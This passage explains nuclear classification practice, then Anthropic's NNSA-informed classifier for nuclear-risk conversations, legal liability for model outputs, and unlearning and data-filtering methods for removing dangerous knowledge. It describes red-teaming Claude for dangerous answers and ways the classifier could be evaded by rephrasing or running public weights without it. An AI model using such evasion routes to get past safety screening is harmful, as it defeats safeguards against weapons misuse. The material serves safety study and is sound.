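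Environmental data raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Regulators often ask for raw measurements of every chemical in a site's soil, air and water, and a pattern in the measurements could link a chemical to a classified process. DOE now presumes that the mere presence of a material at one of its sites is unclassified, which removes some of these cases, but reviewers still have to look for patterns that reveal what the material is for.

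### Ranges that overlap

A reader can combine numbers without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose the Kestrel guide keeps the sensor's exact weight secret but allows "broad ranges". One office publishes a weight of 20 to 150 kg, and another publishes "less than 25 kg". These ranges are 130 kg and 25 kg wide, so each looks safe on its own, but together they narrow the weight to between 20 and 25 kg.

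The guide's writer can prevent this by fixing non-overlapping ranges in advance. If the only permitted statements are "less than 20 kg" and "20 to 150 kg", two truthful offices will always give the same one. The examples of open yield ranges in Part 1045, "less than 20 kilotons" and "20-150 kilotons", also don't overlap.

Other facts can narrow a fixed range. If a brochure adds that Kestrel is lighter than an older sensor, and the older sensor's weight of 30 kg is public, a reader can work out that Kestrel weighs between 20 and 30 kg. The brochure's reviewer therefore has to know what else is already public.

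### Quist's case against secret compilations

Specialists disagree about whether a set of open facts should ever be secret. Quist argued in the next chapter of his book, *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1993), that the answer depends on what the compiler contributes. A clerk can make a table of road distances from public maps, or an alphabetical directory from a jumbled file of names. These are convenient but contain nothing new. An expert who selects the reliable values from published measurements, or comments on their accuracy, adds substantive information.

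Quist would classify the expert's compilation if the added information is secret, either by itself or through association with the rest. That is how reviewers treat any document. He would leave the clerk's compilation unclassified if every item in it is unclassified. An adversary can collect the same items, so classifying the compilation would cost money without protecting anything, and would make people take the classification system less seriously.

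Quist concludes that if a clerk's compilation does reveal a secret, officials probably made a mistake earlier by leaving all the items open. They should have judged each item as if its reader were an expert who knew everything already released on the subject. The Atomic Energy Commission gave similar advice in 1959 about production and shipping records. One record might show a trivial quantity, but enough of them would reveal an important total, so the Commission wanted enough records classified to prevent anyone from adding them up.

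Part 1045 departs from Quist's rule by allowing a set to be classified for its completeness alone, even if a clerk put it together. A reasonable argument for this is that someone who has found 500 addresses does not know whether there is a 501st. They could find out from an officially complete list, but not from any individual address. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear power, took this view in guidance that Quist quotes: compilations are generally unclassified, but the fact that one is complete for its purpose may be classified.

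Quist also argues that releasing an unclassified item does no damage by definition, so releasing any number of them together does none either, just as zeros add up to zero. He concedes in a note that this argument can fail if officials weigh risks against benefits, as they do for RD under Part 1045.

Suppose that each of 100 records has a risk of 1 and a benefit of 2. An official who considers them one at a time will release them all. But if the risks are independent and every record provides the same benefit, such as a better public understanding of one program, then releasing the full set has a risk of 100 and a benefit of only 2. The total risk outweighs the benefit, even though each decision was correct on its own.

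The arithmetic also suggests that many items at one level could together justify the next level up. On Quist's illustrative scale, disclosing a Confidential item does 1 unit of damage and disclosing a Secret item does 100, so a report with 100 different Confidential items should be Secret. The items must differ in substance, because disclosing 100 passwords to the same computer is hardly worse than disclosing one. Quist doubted that anyone could apply this rule. Two reports with 60 and 50 items would each be Confidential, but an employee without access to Secret RD could read both and end up with 110 items.

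### Four court cases

Quist reviewed four cases in which people had requested compilations under the Freedom of Information Act. The cases show how much judges defer to an agency that says a set is more sensitive than its parts. They don't settle how Part 1045 applies, because the disputes were with the Department of Defense, the Army and the National Security Council rather than DOE.

The requester did best in *Florence v. Department of Defense* (1976). The department had classified an index of technical reports because it thought the titles together revealed research trends. The court ordered the department to release all the unclassified titles, and the department then released the index too. The judge never ruled on whether the index had been properly classified.

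In *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), the council refused to release even the unclassified titles of its policy memoranda, arguing that a foreign analyst could learn from them which issues worried the government and how it reacted to events. The court agreed, but left the requester free to seek an edited list in scrambled order. The original list was chronological and dated, which Quist counts as substantive information added to the titles.

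*Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982) is harder to reconcile with his rule. A reporter asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 major combat units. Under an Army regulation, a single unit's ratings were unclassified, and the trial court ordered the full set released, pointing out that different people could request the ratings one unit at a time. The appeals court reversed, accepting that the full set had an "added factor" of sensitivity.

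Quist attributes the result mainly to the court's deference. But he also admits that a reader could deduce the supposed added factor, the Army's combat potential, from the individual ratings. So by his own test, the compiler had added nothing to the set the court let the Army withhold. The Army had meanwhile changed its regulation to make a single unit's ratings Confidential, the remedy Quist would have recommended.

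In the last case, *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987), the appeals court accepted that DoD could classify its bulletins of report abstracts as compilations, but it sent the case back with several questions, including whether a significant number of the entries also appeared in a catalog that public libraries held. The trial court still refused the request.

### No natural stopping point

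An association is complete when its facts entail the secret, but there is no comparable test for when a collection becomes a classified compilation. Quist repeats a puzzle in which the location of one missile silo is open and the locations of all 500 are secret. How should a list of 23 be classified, or a list of 499? Some guides for communications equipment classified a "substantially complete" inventory without defining the phrase. A derivative classifier who sets the threshold at 85 or 95 percent is making a new decision about what is secret, which derivative classifiers have no authority to do.

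The problem extends to whole collections. An earlier version of the chapter, Quist's *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991), quotes a 1950 letter in which the Atomic Energy Commission told a contractor to protect files of Secret documents as Top Secret if someone could calculate Top Secret information from them. Quist thought this improper. By similar reasoning, any good physics library might be secret, since librarians select and arrange books and try to make their collections complete. Part 1045 does not clearly rule this out, because "matter" includes "any combination of physical documents".

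As a safeguard, DOE requires a topic in a classification guide or a ruling by the Director before a collection of open reports can be classified. A reviewer cannot make that decision alone. The Director would also have to consider how widely known the information is, and so would be very unlikely to rule that a public library's collection is classified.

This answers the worry about overeager reviewers, but it leaves the Director to solve the puzzle about the silos. The Director could write a topic that makes any list of more than 50 locations Secret. Reviewers would then agree with each other, but an author could still publish 50 locations one month and another 50 the next. To stop that, the Director would have to classify individual locations, as Quist proposed.

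A defender of the rule could reply that secrecy is still worthwhile if it makes an adversary do the work of collecting. Quist considered an exception for compilations that took substantial effort, perhaps the 15 person-years used as a guideline in the Manhattan Project. He rejected it, partly because clerical work requires no expertise and partly because most American courts do not grant copyright for labor alone. The comparison with copyright is weak because copyright rewards authors, whereas this kind of secrecy is meant to delay an adversary, and clerical work takes time even if it requires no expertise. A better reason to reject the exception today is that computers, including AI models, can do much of the collecting quickly.

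### Secrets that are already in print

Under section 1045.60, an unauthorized disclosure of classified information "does not automatically result in its declassification". If the disclosure is sufficiently authoritative or credible, the head of the Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security will consider declassifying the information. The presidential order on National Security Information (NSI) also rules out automatic declassification after a leak.

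People with access to nuclear secrets must not confirm or expand on the classification or technical accuracy of classified information in the open literature. The Department of Energy details this policy in a 2014 bulletin, *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature*, which the department's *Statutes, Regulations, and Directives for Classification Program* still listed in August 2026. A comment is any activity that would help an uncleared person find the information, or confirm that it is classified or correct.

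For unmarked publications, the bulletin allows a good deal:

- Employees may read, keep, print and send articles that contain secrets, unless the government has issued other instructions about a particular leak.
- They may collect publications on a broad subject such as nuclear weapons, but may not limit the collection to those that contain classified information.
- They may cite a well-known work if the vast majority of it is unclassified and the citation does not point to the secret.
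- They may not annotate a publication to indicate that it contains a secret or that a classified passage is accurate.

The ban on selective collections follows from the same idea as classification by compilation. A list of only the articles that contain secrets would save an adversary from guessing which articles to trust, even if every article on it is in a public library.

Documents with classification markings need more care, because a leaked report and a properly released one can look alike. The National Archives has released historical documents that still have their old markings and no sign of declassification. Until the originating agency determines a document's status, an employee must treat it as classified, report it through secure channels and not save or forward it. The department does not require employees to clean a computer if they have only read such a document on it, because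 the cleaning could draw attention to the document.

Copying a sentence from a public source has different consequences from reading it. Suppose a blog names Kestrel's coolant, and an engineer copies the sentence into a report. Under DOE's rules, the report would need a review like any other document that might contain a secret, and the classifier would find that the sentence matches topic 104.2. The report would be Confidential even though the blog remained online. Coming from someone who works on Kestrel, the name looks like a fact rather than one blogger's claim.

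### What a confirmation adds

A reader of the blog has to decide how far to believe it. Suppose that she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it has named the right coolant, or odds of 1 to 4. An official response changes the odds according to how likely officials are to give that response in each case:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the response if the claim is true ÷ chance of the response if it is false)

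A reader who finds a claim on a blog has one possible answer among several. If officials confirm only true claims, an official's confirmation removes all her doubt, and she can stop considering the alternatives.

A refusal to answer can also be informative. Suppose officials refuse to discuss every true claim and half of the false ones, and deny the other half. A refusal is then twice as likely if the claim is true. Someone who gave a claim a 20 percent chance of being true (odds of 1 to 4) would raise her estimate to 33 percent (odds of 1 to 2) after a refusal. If officials give the same answer to every claim, that answer is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and she learns nothing from it.

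The Department of Energy warns its employees about this and suggests a standard reply to any question in a classified subject area: "We do not comment on this type of information." Employees also may not disclose that a publication is under review, because a review would suggest that someone had found something in it worth checking. The person who submitted the publication may learn the result.

### Widely printed and widely known

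The no-comment policy can be consistent with the criterion in Part 1045 against classifying widely known information, though they seem to conflict, if "known" means more than "published". A claim about Kestrel's coolant may appear on a thousand websites that all copied it from one anonymous post. Experts may still doubt it, so official confirmation would help an adversary. If independent engineers have taken a Kestrel apart and published the same result, confirmation would add little, and the criterion favors declassification.

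Another argument against letting publication automatically end secrecy is that it would encourage leaks, since anyone with access could then declassify a fact without officials' approval. This argument doesn't apply to official releases. Quist (1991) cites an espionage case in which the judge told the jury that weapons information did not relate to the national defense if Congress or DoD had made it public and the general public could lawfully find it.

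The policy can prevent the people best able to correct a public error from doing so. A cleared physicist who sees a wrong figure in a newspaper can't correct it if that would reveal the right one. DOE allows official discussion when safety, public health or the environment requires it, but other public debates have to go on without the people who know the answer.

Declassifying a leaked fact confirms it in the most authoritative way possible. This does the least harm when everyone already believes the leak, which is also when keeping the fact secret looks most absurd. While the leak is still in doubt, officials have a reason to wait. Part 1045 sets no deadline for deciding whether to declassify and does not define "sufficiently authoritative or credible", so a fact can stay classified for years after most interested readers accept it.

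## Why guides are partly secret, and what was shared with an AI company

Employees of the Department of Energy (DOE) may not make a collection of only articles that contain nuclear secrets, because such a collection would show an adversary what to read. A classification guide is a more complete list of the same kind, so DOE limits who may read its guides, and some are classified.

### What a topic can reveal

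The topics that are easiest to apply can be the most damaging to publish. Suppose that Kestrel, the invented heat sensor, cannot see through fog, and that its agency wants to hide this weakness. The agency could word the topic in several ways:

- "Fact that Kestrel cannot detect targets in fog" leaves a reviewer in little doubt, but anyone who reads the line has learned the secret.
- "Effect of fog on detection" omits the answer but suggests that fog matters.
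- "Effects of weather" suggests much less, but it would also classify a harmless remark about rain, unless the agency added subtopics and gave away more.

The classification levels also help an adversary. In the Kestrel guide, the exact range is Secret and the coolant's name is only Confidential, so a spy with time to copy one file would know to take the range tests. A written reason for classifying the range would be even more useful, because it would reveal what the agency fears someone could do with that number.

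### What DOE deleted from two guides

Department of Energy reviewers examined TCG-NAS-2, the guide for nuclear assembly systems, in November 2019 and again in June 2021. The copy that the department released omits the titles of all nine chapters, the list of figures, and nearly everything after the introduction. Each chapter keeps the heading "Reasons for Classification", but the reasons under it are removed. The remaining text explains such things as how to read a range of levels and whom a reviewer should ask when two topics conflict.

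A little information survives by accident or indifference. The page numbers show that the topics in chapter 5 fill 14 pages and those in chapter 6 only one, so DOE evidently has much more to rule on in chapter 5. In two places the word "Otherwise" remains with a U nearby, which means that something there is unclassified, but a reader cannot tell what.

The deletions cite Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers information that another law specifically protects. For nuclear weapons, that law is presumably the Atomic Energy Act.

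By contrast, CG-HR-3, the guide for old records, was not classified. The Department of Energy (DOE) had marked it Official Use Only, and the released copy shows all 17 chapter titles, including those on unrecovered nuclear weapons and on intelligence. In its June 2006 cover letter, DOE described the deleted passages as unclassified but sensitive. It withheld them under Exemption 2, which covers an agency's internal rules and practices. Courts at the time read this to include internal material that could help someone get around the law, a category known as "High 2". DOE argued that the deleted text would show terrorists its methods for protecting information and so help defeat them.

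This reason is plausible for some topics. If a guide classified the details of one alarm system, a reader would learn that the site relied on that alarm. But DOE gave the same general reason for every deletion, so an outsider cannot judge how many deletions it fits.

According to the introduction to TCG-NAS-2, this use of Exemption 2 ended in March 2011. DOE now gives classification guidance as an example of information that may fall under Exemption 7, which covers law enforcement. DOE interprets law enforcement to include preventing illegal acts.

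Most government employees cannot read the guides either. The eCFR text of Part 1045 requires agencies to limit even unclassified DOE guides and bulletins to people who need them for their work. The same limit applies to any other unclassified document that contains a guide's topics, such as a memo that copies a few of them.

### Exactness and readership

DOE's public and restricted documents form a rough scale:

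| Document | What a reader learns | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Presumptions in section 1045.80 | Broad areas that are usually RD or usually unclassified | Anyone |
| Booklet of RD and FRD indicators | Subject areas and warning words, without rulings | Anyone |
| CG-HR-3 | Rulings on old National Security Information (NSI) | People who need it for their work; the public has a redacted copy |
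| TCG-NAS-2 | Rulings on one part of weapon design | People cleared for Secret Restricted Data (RD) who need it; the public has little more than the introduction |

The more exact a specification of secrets is, the fewer people may read it. For nuclear subjects, clearance requirements reduce the number further. According to the Department of Energy's booklet of indicators, someone outside the Department of Defense needs a "Q" clearance to see Secret RD. An "L" clearance is enough for Secret NSI, but its holder could not read the complete TCG-NAS-2.

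The trade-off applies only to information that is still secret. DOE's compilations of declassification decisions are public and often very exact, because they mostly list information that is no longer classified. When they mention something that remains classified, they usually describe it in a few general words.

This arrangement works well enough inside the government, where a reviewer without the guide can send a document to someone who has it. It is harder for a company whose product answers questions from the public. The company needs to recognize a dangerous question within seconds, and the people who know exactly which answers are dangerous may not tell it.

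### The nuclear risk indicators

In one well-documented case, an AI developer received one such specification. In April 2024 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the partnership also looked for ways to use Claude safely in top secret environments.

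NNSA staff spent a year "red teaming" Claude in a secure environment, which meant trying to get dangerous answers out of it. They used what they learned to write a list of "nuclear risk indicators". According to Anthropic, the indicators were meant to distinguish possible attempts to develop nuclear weapons from ordinary conversations about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the agency to share it with Anthropic.

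Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier, which the company announced on August 21, 2025. "Classifier" here means an AI system that sorts text, like a spam filter, not a person trained to classify documents for DOE. The classifier screens conversations and does not remove any knowledge from Claude.

The announcement understandably does not reproduce the indicators or report how much Claude knew about weapons. Under TCG-NAS-2, an evaluation by American experts that confirms or undermines foreign nuclear information can itself be RD. DOE warns in its booklet that even a simple statement on whether a foreign design is viable would qualify. If an NNSA physicist had told Anthropic that one of Claude's answers was right, the remark could have revealed as much as a ruling in a guide. A list that describes suspicious conversations can avoid this problem, because NNSA does not have to say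 which answers are correct.

Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations, so the two sides tested the classifier on invented messages, called synthetic prompts. NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic generated hundreds more from them. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores agreed with the intended labels of harmful or benign. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process.

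### What the test figures imply

Anthropic reported these results from preliminary testing:

- The classifier detected 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts.
- It flagged none of the benign prompts.
- It labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly.

The last figure depends on the mix of prompts, which can be worked out from the other two. If *p* is the share of concerning prompts, then:

0.948*p* + (1 − *p*) = 0.962

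*p* = 0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73

About 73 percent of the test prompts were therefore concerning. That is a sensible share for finding out what the classifier misses, but Anthropic points out that nuclear conversations are rare on Claude, and attempts to build a weapon must be a small fraction of those. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when concerning conversations are so rare. If one conversation in 10,000 were concerning, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99 percent accurate.

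The number of false alarms matters much more, and the test was too small to measure it well. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 synthetic prompts. With 300 prompts, about 220 would have been concerning, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of those. The other 80 or so would have been benign, and it flagged none of them. But a classifier that wrongly flags 3.7 percent of benign prompts would still have a 5 percent chance of flagging none out of 80, because 0.963^80 is about 0.05. The result is therefore compatible with a true false-positive rate from zero to nearly 4 percent.

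That range makes an enormous difference in practice. Suppose that people have a million conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects, and that 100 of them are concerning. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. The rest of the outcome depends on its false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Benign conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
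| 1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 3.7% | 37,000 | 0.3% |

These numbers are only illustrations, since Anthropic has not published the real proportions. The rates also would not apply to all of Claude's traffic. The benign test prompts were presumably closer to questions about reactor fuel than to requests for cake recipes, which are much easier to identify as harmless.

The detection rate has a different weakness. Anthropic used NNSA's examples to generate the test and NNSA's indicators to build the classifier, so any way of approaching the subject that NNSA overlooked could be missing from both without lowering the score. Someone who wants to build a weapon also has a reason to disguise the question, unlike the writer of a clearly labeled test prompt.

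### Real conversations

Anthropic has deployed the classifier experimentally, alongside its other safeguards, to monitor a percentage of Claude's traffic. The company found real conversations "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic ones, but thinks the classifier still performed well.

The classifier soon raised false alarms when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, flagging some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic corrected these errors with a second step called hierarchical summarization, which examines several flagged conversations together. With the added context, the system classified them as harmless discussions of current affairs. Anthropic does not say how many false alarms there were, so they cannot be used to estimate the false-positive rate.

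When an archivist refers an old record to DOE, someone there can check it against a guide. Anthropic's second step uses more of the conversation than the first, but it has no list of rulings to check against. It also cannot catch a conversation that the classifier failed to flag.

Some evidence suggests that the classifier catches what it should. Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it had been deployed, were sending Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged them. This is a better test than the synthetic prompts in one respect, because the testers were not writing for the classifier, but they were still employees trying to sound dangerous. Anthropic does not say how many of their prompts the classifier missed.

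Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable AI models, so that other companies could build similar safeguards with NNSA. In a later announcement about the Genesis Mission, Anthropic listed the classifier among its past projects with DOE. Wider adoption would bring back the problem DOE has with its guides. Every additional company that receives the indicators is another place they could leak from, and anyone who had them could rephrase a question until it no longer matched.

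### When a private company's model produces a secret

Suppose a model gives a private user an accurate answer about a part of weapon design that is still secret. No government employee wrote the answer, and nobody copied it from a classified document. The indicators do not settle the legal question of whether the answer is RD.

In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue that it may well be. They read the Atomic Energy Act to mean that RD is born classified, no matter who creates it or how. Communicating RD is a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law.

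Zhang and Henderson's main precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland had written a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb using interviews and public sources. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it presented certain concepts together for the first time, which is essentially the argument for classification by association. The judge temporarily blocked publication, with some apprehension. He also seemed to accept that the publisher had reason to expect harm once the government had shown that the information could be harmful. Zhang and Henderson think a court could reason the same way about an AI developer, especially one that has publicly warned of such risks.

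They conclude that there is a "high chance" of liability for a model's output even if the model pieced it together from public sources. That seems too strong. The precedent is a preliminary order from one trial judge, which does not bind other courts, and the government dropped the case later in 1979 after a newspaper published similar material. A developer that screens conversations could also argue that it was trying to prevent the harm.

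Zhang and Henderson do not discuss section 1045.90 of DOE's regulation, which reserves decisions about privately generated information for the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy. A derivative classifier who saw the model's answer online therefore could not classify it, and neither could the Director of the Office of Classification. This suggests that, at least for DOE's purposes, private information becomes RD only when one of those two officials decides that it is. But the Act's definition covers "all data" on its subjects, with no exception for private work, and a regulation cannot narrow a statute. The section also leaves unclear whether DOE needs a new decision when a private person independently arrives at a fact that a guide already classifies.

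The rule makes sense for an inventor with one new process, since only the highest level of government should be able to make a citizen's own work secret. It works badly for a chatbot, because two officials cannot rule on thousands of differently worded answers. They could classify the underlying information instead, but the required notice in the Federal Register, even without details, might suggest to readers that some private system had produced something correct.

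The same answer might have a different status if an NNSA employee obtained it while testing the model. Part 1045 counts anything produced by or for the government as government information. DOE's ordinary procedures would therefore presumably apply, and a derivative classifier could compare the answer with a guide.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test their models. They especially worry about smaller companies, which lack the informal contacts with officials that the largest laboratories have. The government could publish guidance on whom to contact and when to ask for a test, but it would probably have to classify any threshold exact enough to settle hard cases. Zhang and Henderson also think state laws on the subject may be invalid, because the Act may already give the federal government exclusive control over nuclear information.

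The legal risk could extend to the model itself. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if a developer can stop a model from communicating a secret, perhaps only the model's outputs would be "born secret". But if the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) and people can retrieve the secret from them, the weights might be RD too. A screening system like Anthropic's offers little protection then, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the classifier. The developer would have to keep the knowledge out of the weights during training or remove it before release.

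## How AI unlearning specifies what to remove

A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights by removing the documents that contain it from the training data. Alternatively, the developer can train the model on everything and then use unlearning, which changes the weights so that the model loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Both approaches require the developer to specify what the model should not know.

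### The forget set and the retain set

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, mostly words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers measure the quality of these predictions with a number called the loss:

loss = average of −log(probability of the correct next token)

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 50 percent, its loss on that token is 0.69. At 1 percent, the loss is 4.6. Ordinary training lowers the loss gradually by changing the weights in many small steps.

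For unlearning, a developer collects two sets of examples. The forget set shows what the model should lose, and the retain set shows what it should keep. A common method then adjusts the weights to make this total as small as possible:

total = loss on the retain set − λ × loss on the forget set

Because of the minus sign, the total falls when the model gets worse at predicting the forget set. The positive weight λ sets how much damage to performance on the retain set is acceptable for a given increase in the forget loss. If λ is 0.3, a change that raises the forget loss by 1 lowers the total only if it raises the retain loss by less than 0.3.

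Without the retain term, the method could succeed by making the model bad at everything. Even with it, the total loss has no minimum because the forget loss can grow without limit, so someone has to decide when to stop. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) stopped training once the forget loss was slightly higher than that of a model trained without the forget documents. They reasoned that any further increase would come from general damage to the model.

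Retraining from scratch without the forget documents is the usual ideal in theory, but it costs too much for large models, so most methods only approximate it. *LACUNA* (2026), a study of how precisely unlearning methods find their targets, lists several criteria for a good approximation, including that the model's answers should change substantially for both the forget prompts and paraphrases that were not in the set. The paraphrases matter because a developer can never collect every sentence that expresses a fact.

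### Representation misdirection

Another well-known method changes what happens inside the model instead of directly targeting its predictions. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It works on activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token and passes to the next layer:

1. Choose one layer, and keep an unchanged copy of the model for comparison.
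2. Pick a random direction **u** and multiply it by a constant *c*. The result is a meaningless target for that layer's activations.
3. On text from the forget set, adjust the weights to move the activations toward the target.
4. On text from the retain set, adjust the weights to keep the activations close to those of the unchanged copy.
5. Repeat, changing only the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it.

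The corresponding total is:

total = average of ‖new activations − *c***u**‖² on the forget set + α × average of ‖new activations − old activations‖² on the retain set

Here a larger α protects retained knowledge more, which is the opposite of λ's effect. After RMU, the later layers receive nonsense when the model processes text that resembles the forget set. The procedure affects whatever produces similar activations, including harmless text on a similar subject, and no step in it refers to a particular fact.

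Li and colleagues tested three models on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects and on MMLU, a general test of academic knowledge. With four choices per question, guessing would score 25 percent.

| Model | Dangerous biology | Dangerous computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
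| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

RMU does not transfer easily to every model. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) tested it on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a score that combines forgetting with retained ability. RMU improved the score substantially on Mistral-7B but by no more than 0.01 on versions of Llama, Qwen and Olmo. The best α also varied greatly between models. A forget set that works for one model may therefore do almost nothing for another, at least without new settings.

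### Four ways to specify the target

The equations assume that somebody has already chosen the two sets. Developers and researchers have several ways to specify what a model should lose:

- topic labels, which sort documents by subject;
- chosen corpora, which are collections of documents that someone considers close enough to the dangerous material;
- question sets, which ask about particular facts and can either supply examples to forget or test the result;
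- filters, which check documents before training and exclude those that look dangerous.

Labels, corpora and filters usually apply to whole documents or long passages, but a question can isolate one fact. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls these two scales domain-level and instance-level forgetting. Removing everything about the Harry Potter universe is domain-level forgetting, and removing the statement that Ron is 16 is instance-level. A developer can list the statements in an instance-level request but not everything that belongs to a domain such as biosecurity.

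### WMDP's questions and corpora

The best-known question set for dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published in 2024. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions cover biology, computer security and chemistry, but it has no nuclear section despite its name.

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a total cost of more than $200,000. They started from threat models, which describe the stages of an attack and what an attacker would need to know at each stage. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question.

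A public list of the most dangerous facts would itself help an attacker, so Li and colleagues aimed one step lower. They divided knowledge into three levels: general science, an intermediate level, and information that would directly help someone make a weapon. The questions test the intermediate level, in three ways:

- Precursors are things a person would probably have to know first.
- Neighbors are less sensitive questions near the boundary of a dangerous topic.
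- Components are parts of a dangerous capability, chosen because their uses are mainly offensive.

Li and colleagues also immediately dropped any questions that experts flagged as too sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information. Finally, the team assessed the set against US export controls with help from outside lawyers.

This approach works only if removing the intermediate knowledge also removes the more dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues tested this with a private set of especially hazardous biology questions and found that accuracy on the private and public questions fell together. The result supports using a proxy in biology, but a proxy might not work in a field where knowledge is organized differently.

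Li and colleagues used the questions only to test RMU and specified what to remove with separate corpora, because they wanted to know whether a method could remove a whole subject from limited samples. For biology, they gathered papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, including papers that the question writers had used. For computer security, they searched the code-sharing site GitHub for documents on the relevant topics and kept the best-matching passages. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

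A biology paper can contain one dangerous paragraph among many pages of ordinary science, and RMU treats the whole paper as forget text. A carefully chosen retain set could offset this. Li and colleagues assembled retain sets on biology and computer security, but RMU performed better with a retain set that was very different from the forget set, so they used Wikitext, a collection of general Wikipedia articles.

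On MMLU, the models kept most of their knowledge of college biology and computer science, but their scores on virology and computer security dropped sharply. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU had removed introductory knowledge of both subjects. The only examples of what to keep were general articles, which did little to show where dangerous virology ended and ordinary virology began.

Researchers still use these materials. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), a November paper on a faster unlearning method, uses the WMDP corpora as the forget set and Wikitext as the retain set. Using the same sets makes methods easier to compare, but researchers learn less about whether other sets would be better.

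### Filters over the training data

Filtering happens before training, so there is nothing to unlearn. Developers have to filter an enormous number of documents, so they usually use tools that need little compute, such as keyword lists and small classifiers.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, is the main study of filters for models whose weights are public. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier for hazardous biology caught 98 percent of hazardous documents (its recall), but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous (its precision). Using it removed more than 8 percent of the training data.

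A developer could set a stricter threshold for removal, which would remove fewer harmless documents but miss more hazardous ones. Shilov and colleagues worry that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which would make each missed document more harmful.

Someone with a model's weights can retrain it on the missing subject, but O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models resist this better than unlearned ones. Neither approach stops a user from putting the missing information in the prompt.

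### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues developed Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) for cases where some labels are wrong. It reserves a small part of each layer for the subject that the developer wants to remove. In their main experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads, the parts that combine information from different tokens, and 64 of 4,096 units in another part of the layer. Training then depends on the label:

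| Text | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Labeled as the subject to remove | Only the reserved part changes |
| Confidently labeled as something else | The reserved part is switched off, and the rest learns to work without it |
| Unlabeled | Everything can change |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The developer could also keep a copy from before this step and offer that more capable version to approved users, such as medical researchers.

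The method can tolerate missing labels because of an effect called absorption. Once the reserved part has begun to specialize in a subject, unlabeled text on that subject also changes mainly that part. Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the language to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. The final model had learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabeled Spanish text.

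They also trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. An automatic classifier assigned each article one topic, so an article about a disease might be labeled as medicine even though it contained a lot of biology. They compared SGTM with two filters, one that removed only the biology articles and a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At the same level of general performance, SGTM removed more biology than either filter and kept more knowledge of the neighboring subjects than the strict one.

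Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text, and counted how many biology tokens it needed to match an ordinary model:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filter for biology only | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

RMU evidently left much of the knowledge in the weights. SGTM did as well as strict filtering, but it needed 5 or 6 percent more computing to reach the same general performance. The models tested are tiny by current standards, and the experiments measured prediction loss instead of dangerous abilities. A developer would also have to choose SGTM before training, so it cannot be applied to a finished model.

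### Testing whether entanglement causes damage

Researchers had long suspected that knowledge is harder to remove from a model when it shares more internal structure with knowledge that should stay. They call this sharing entanglement. Earlier studies used the same model and varied the data or the unlearning method, so they could not isolate the model's effect. Wybitul and colleagues kept the data and method the same and used SGTM to make models that differed in entanglement.

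The researchers trained six models with 254 million parameters on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. All the articles labeled as biology, about 3.7 percent of the tokens, formed the forget domain. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed a neighboring domain, which they used only for testing during unlearning. The retain domain was everything else, including history, geography and culture.

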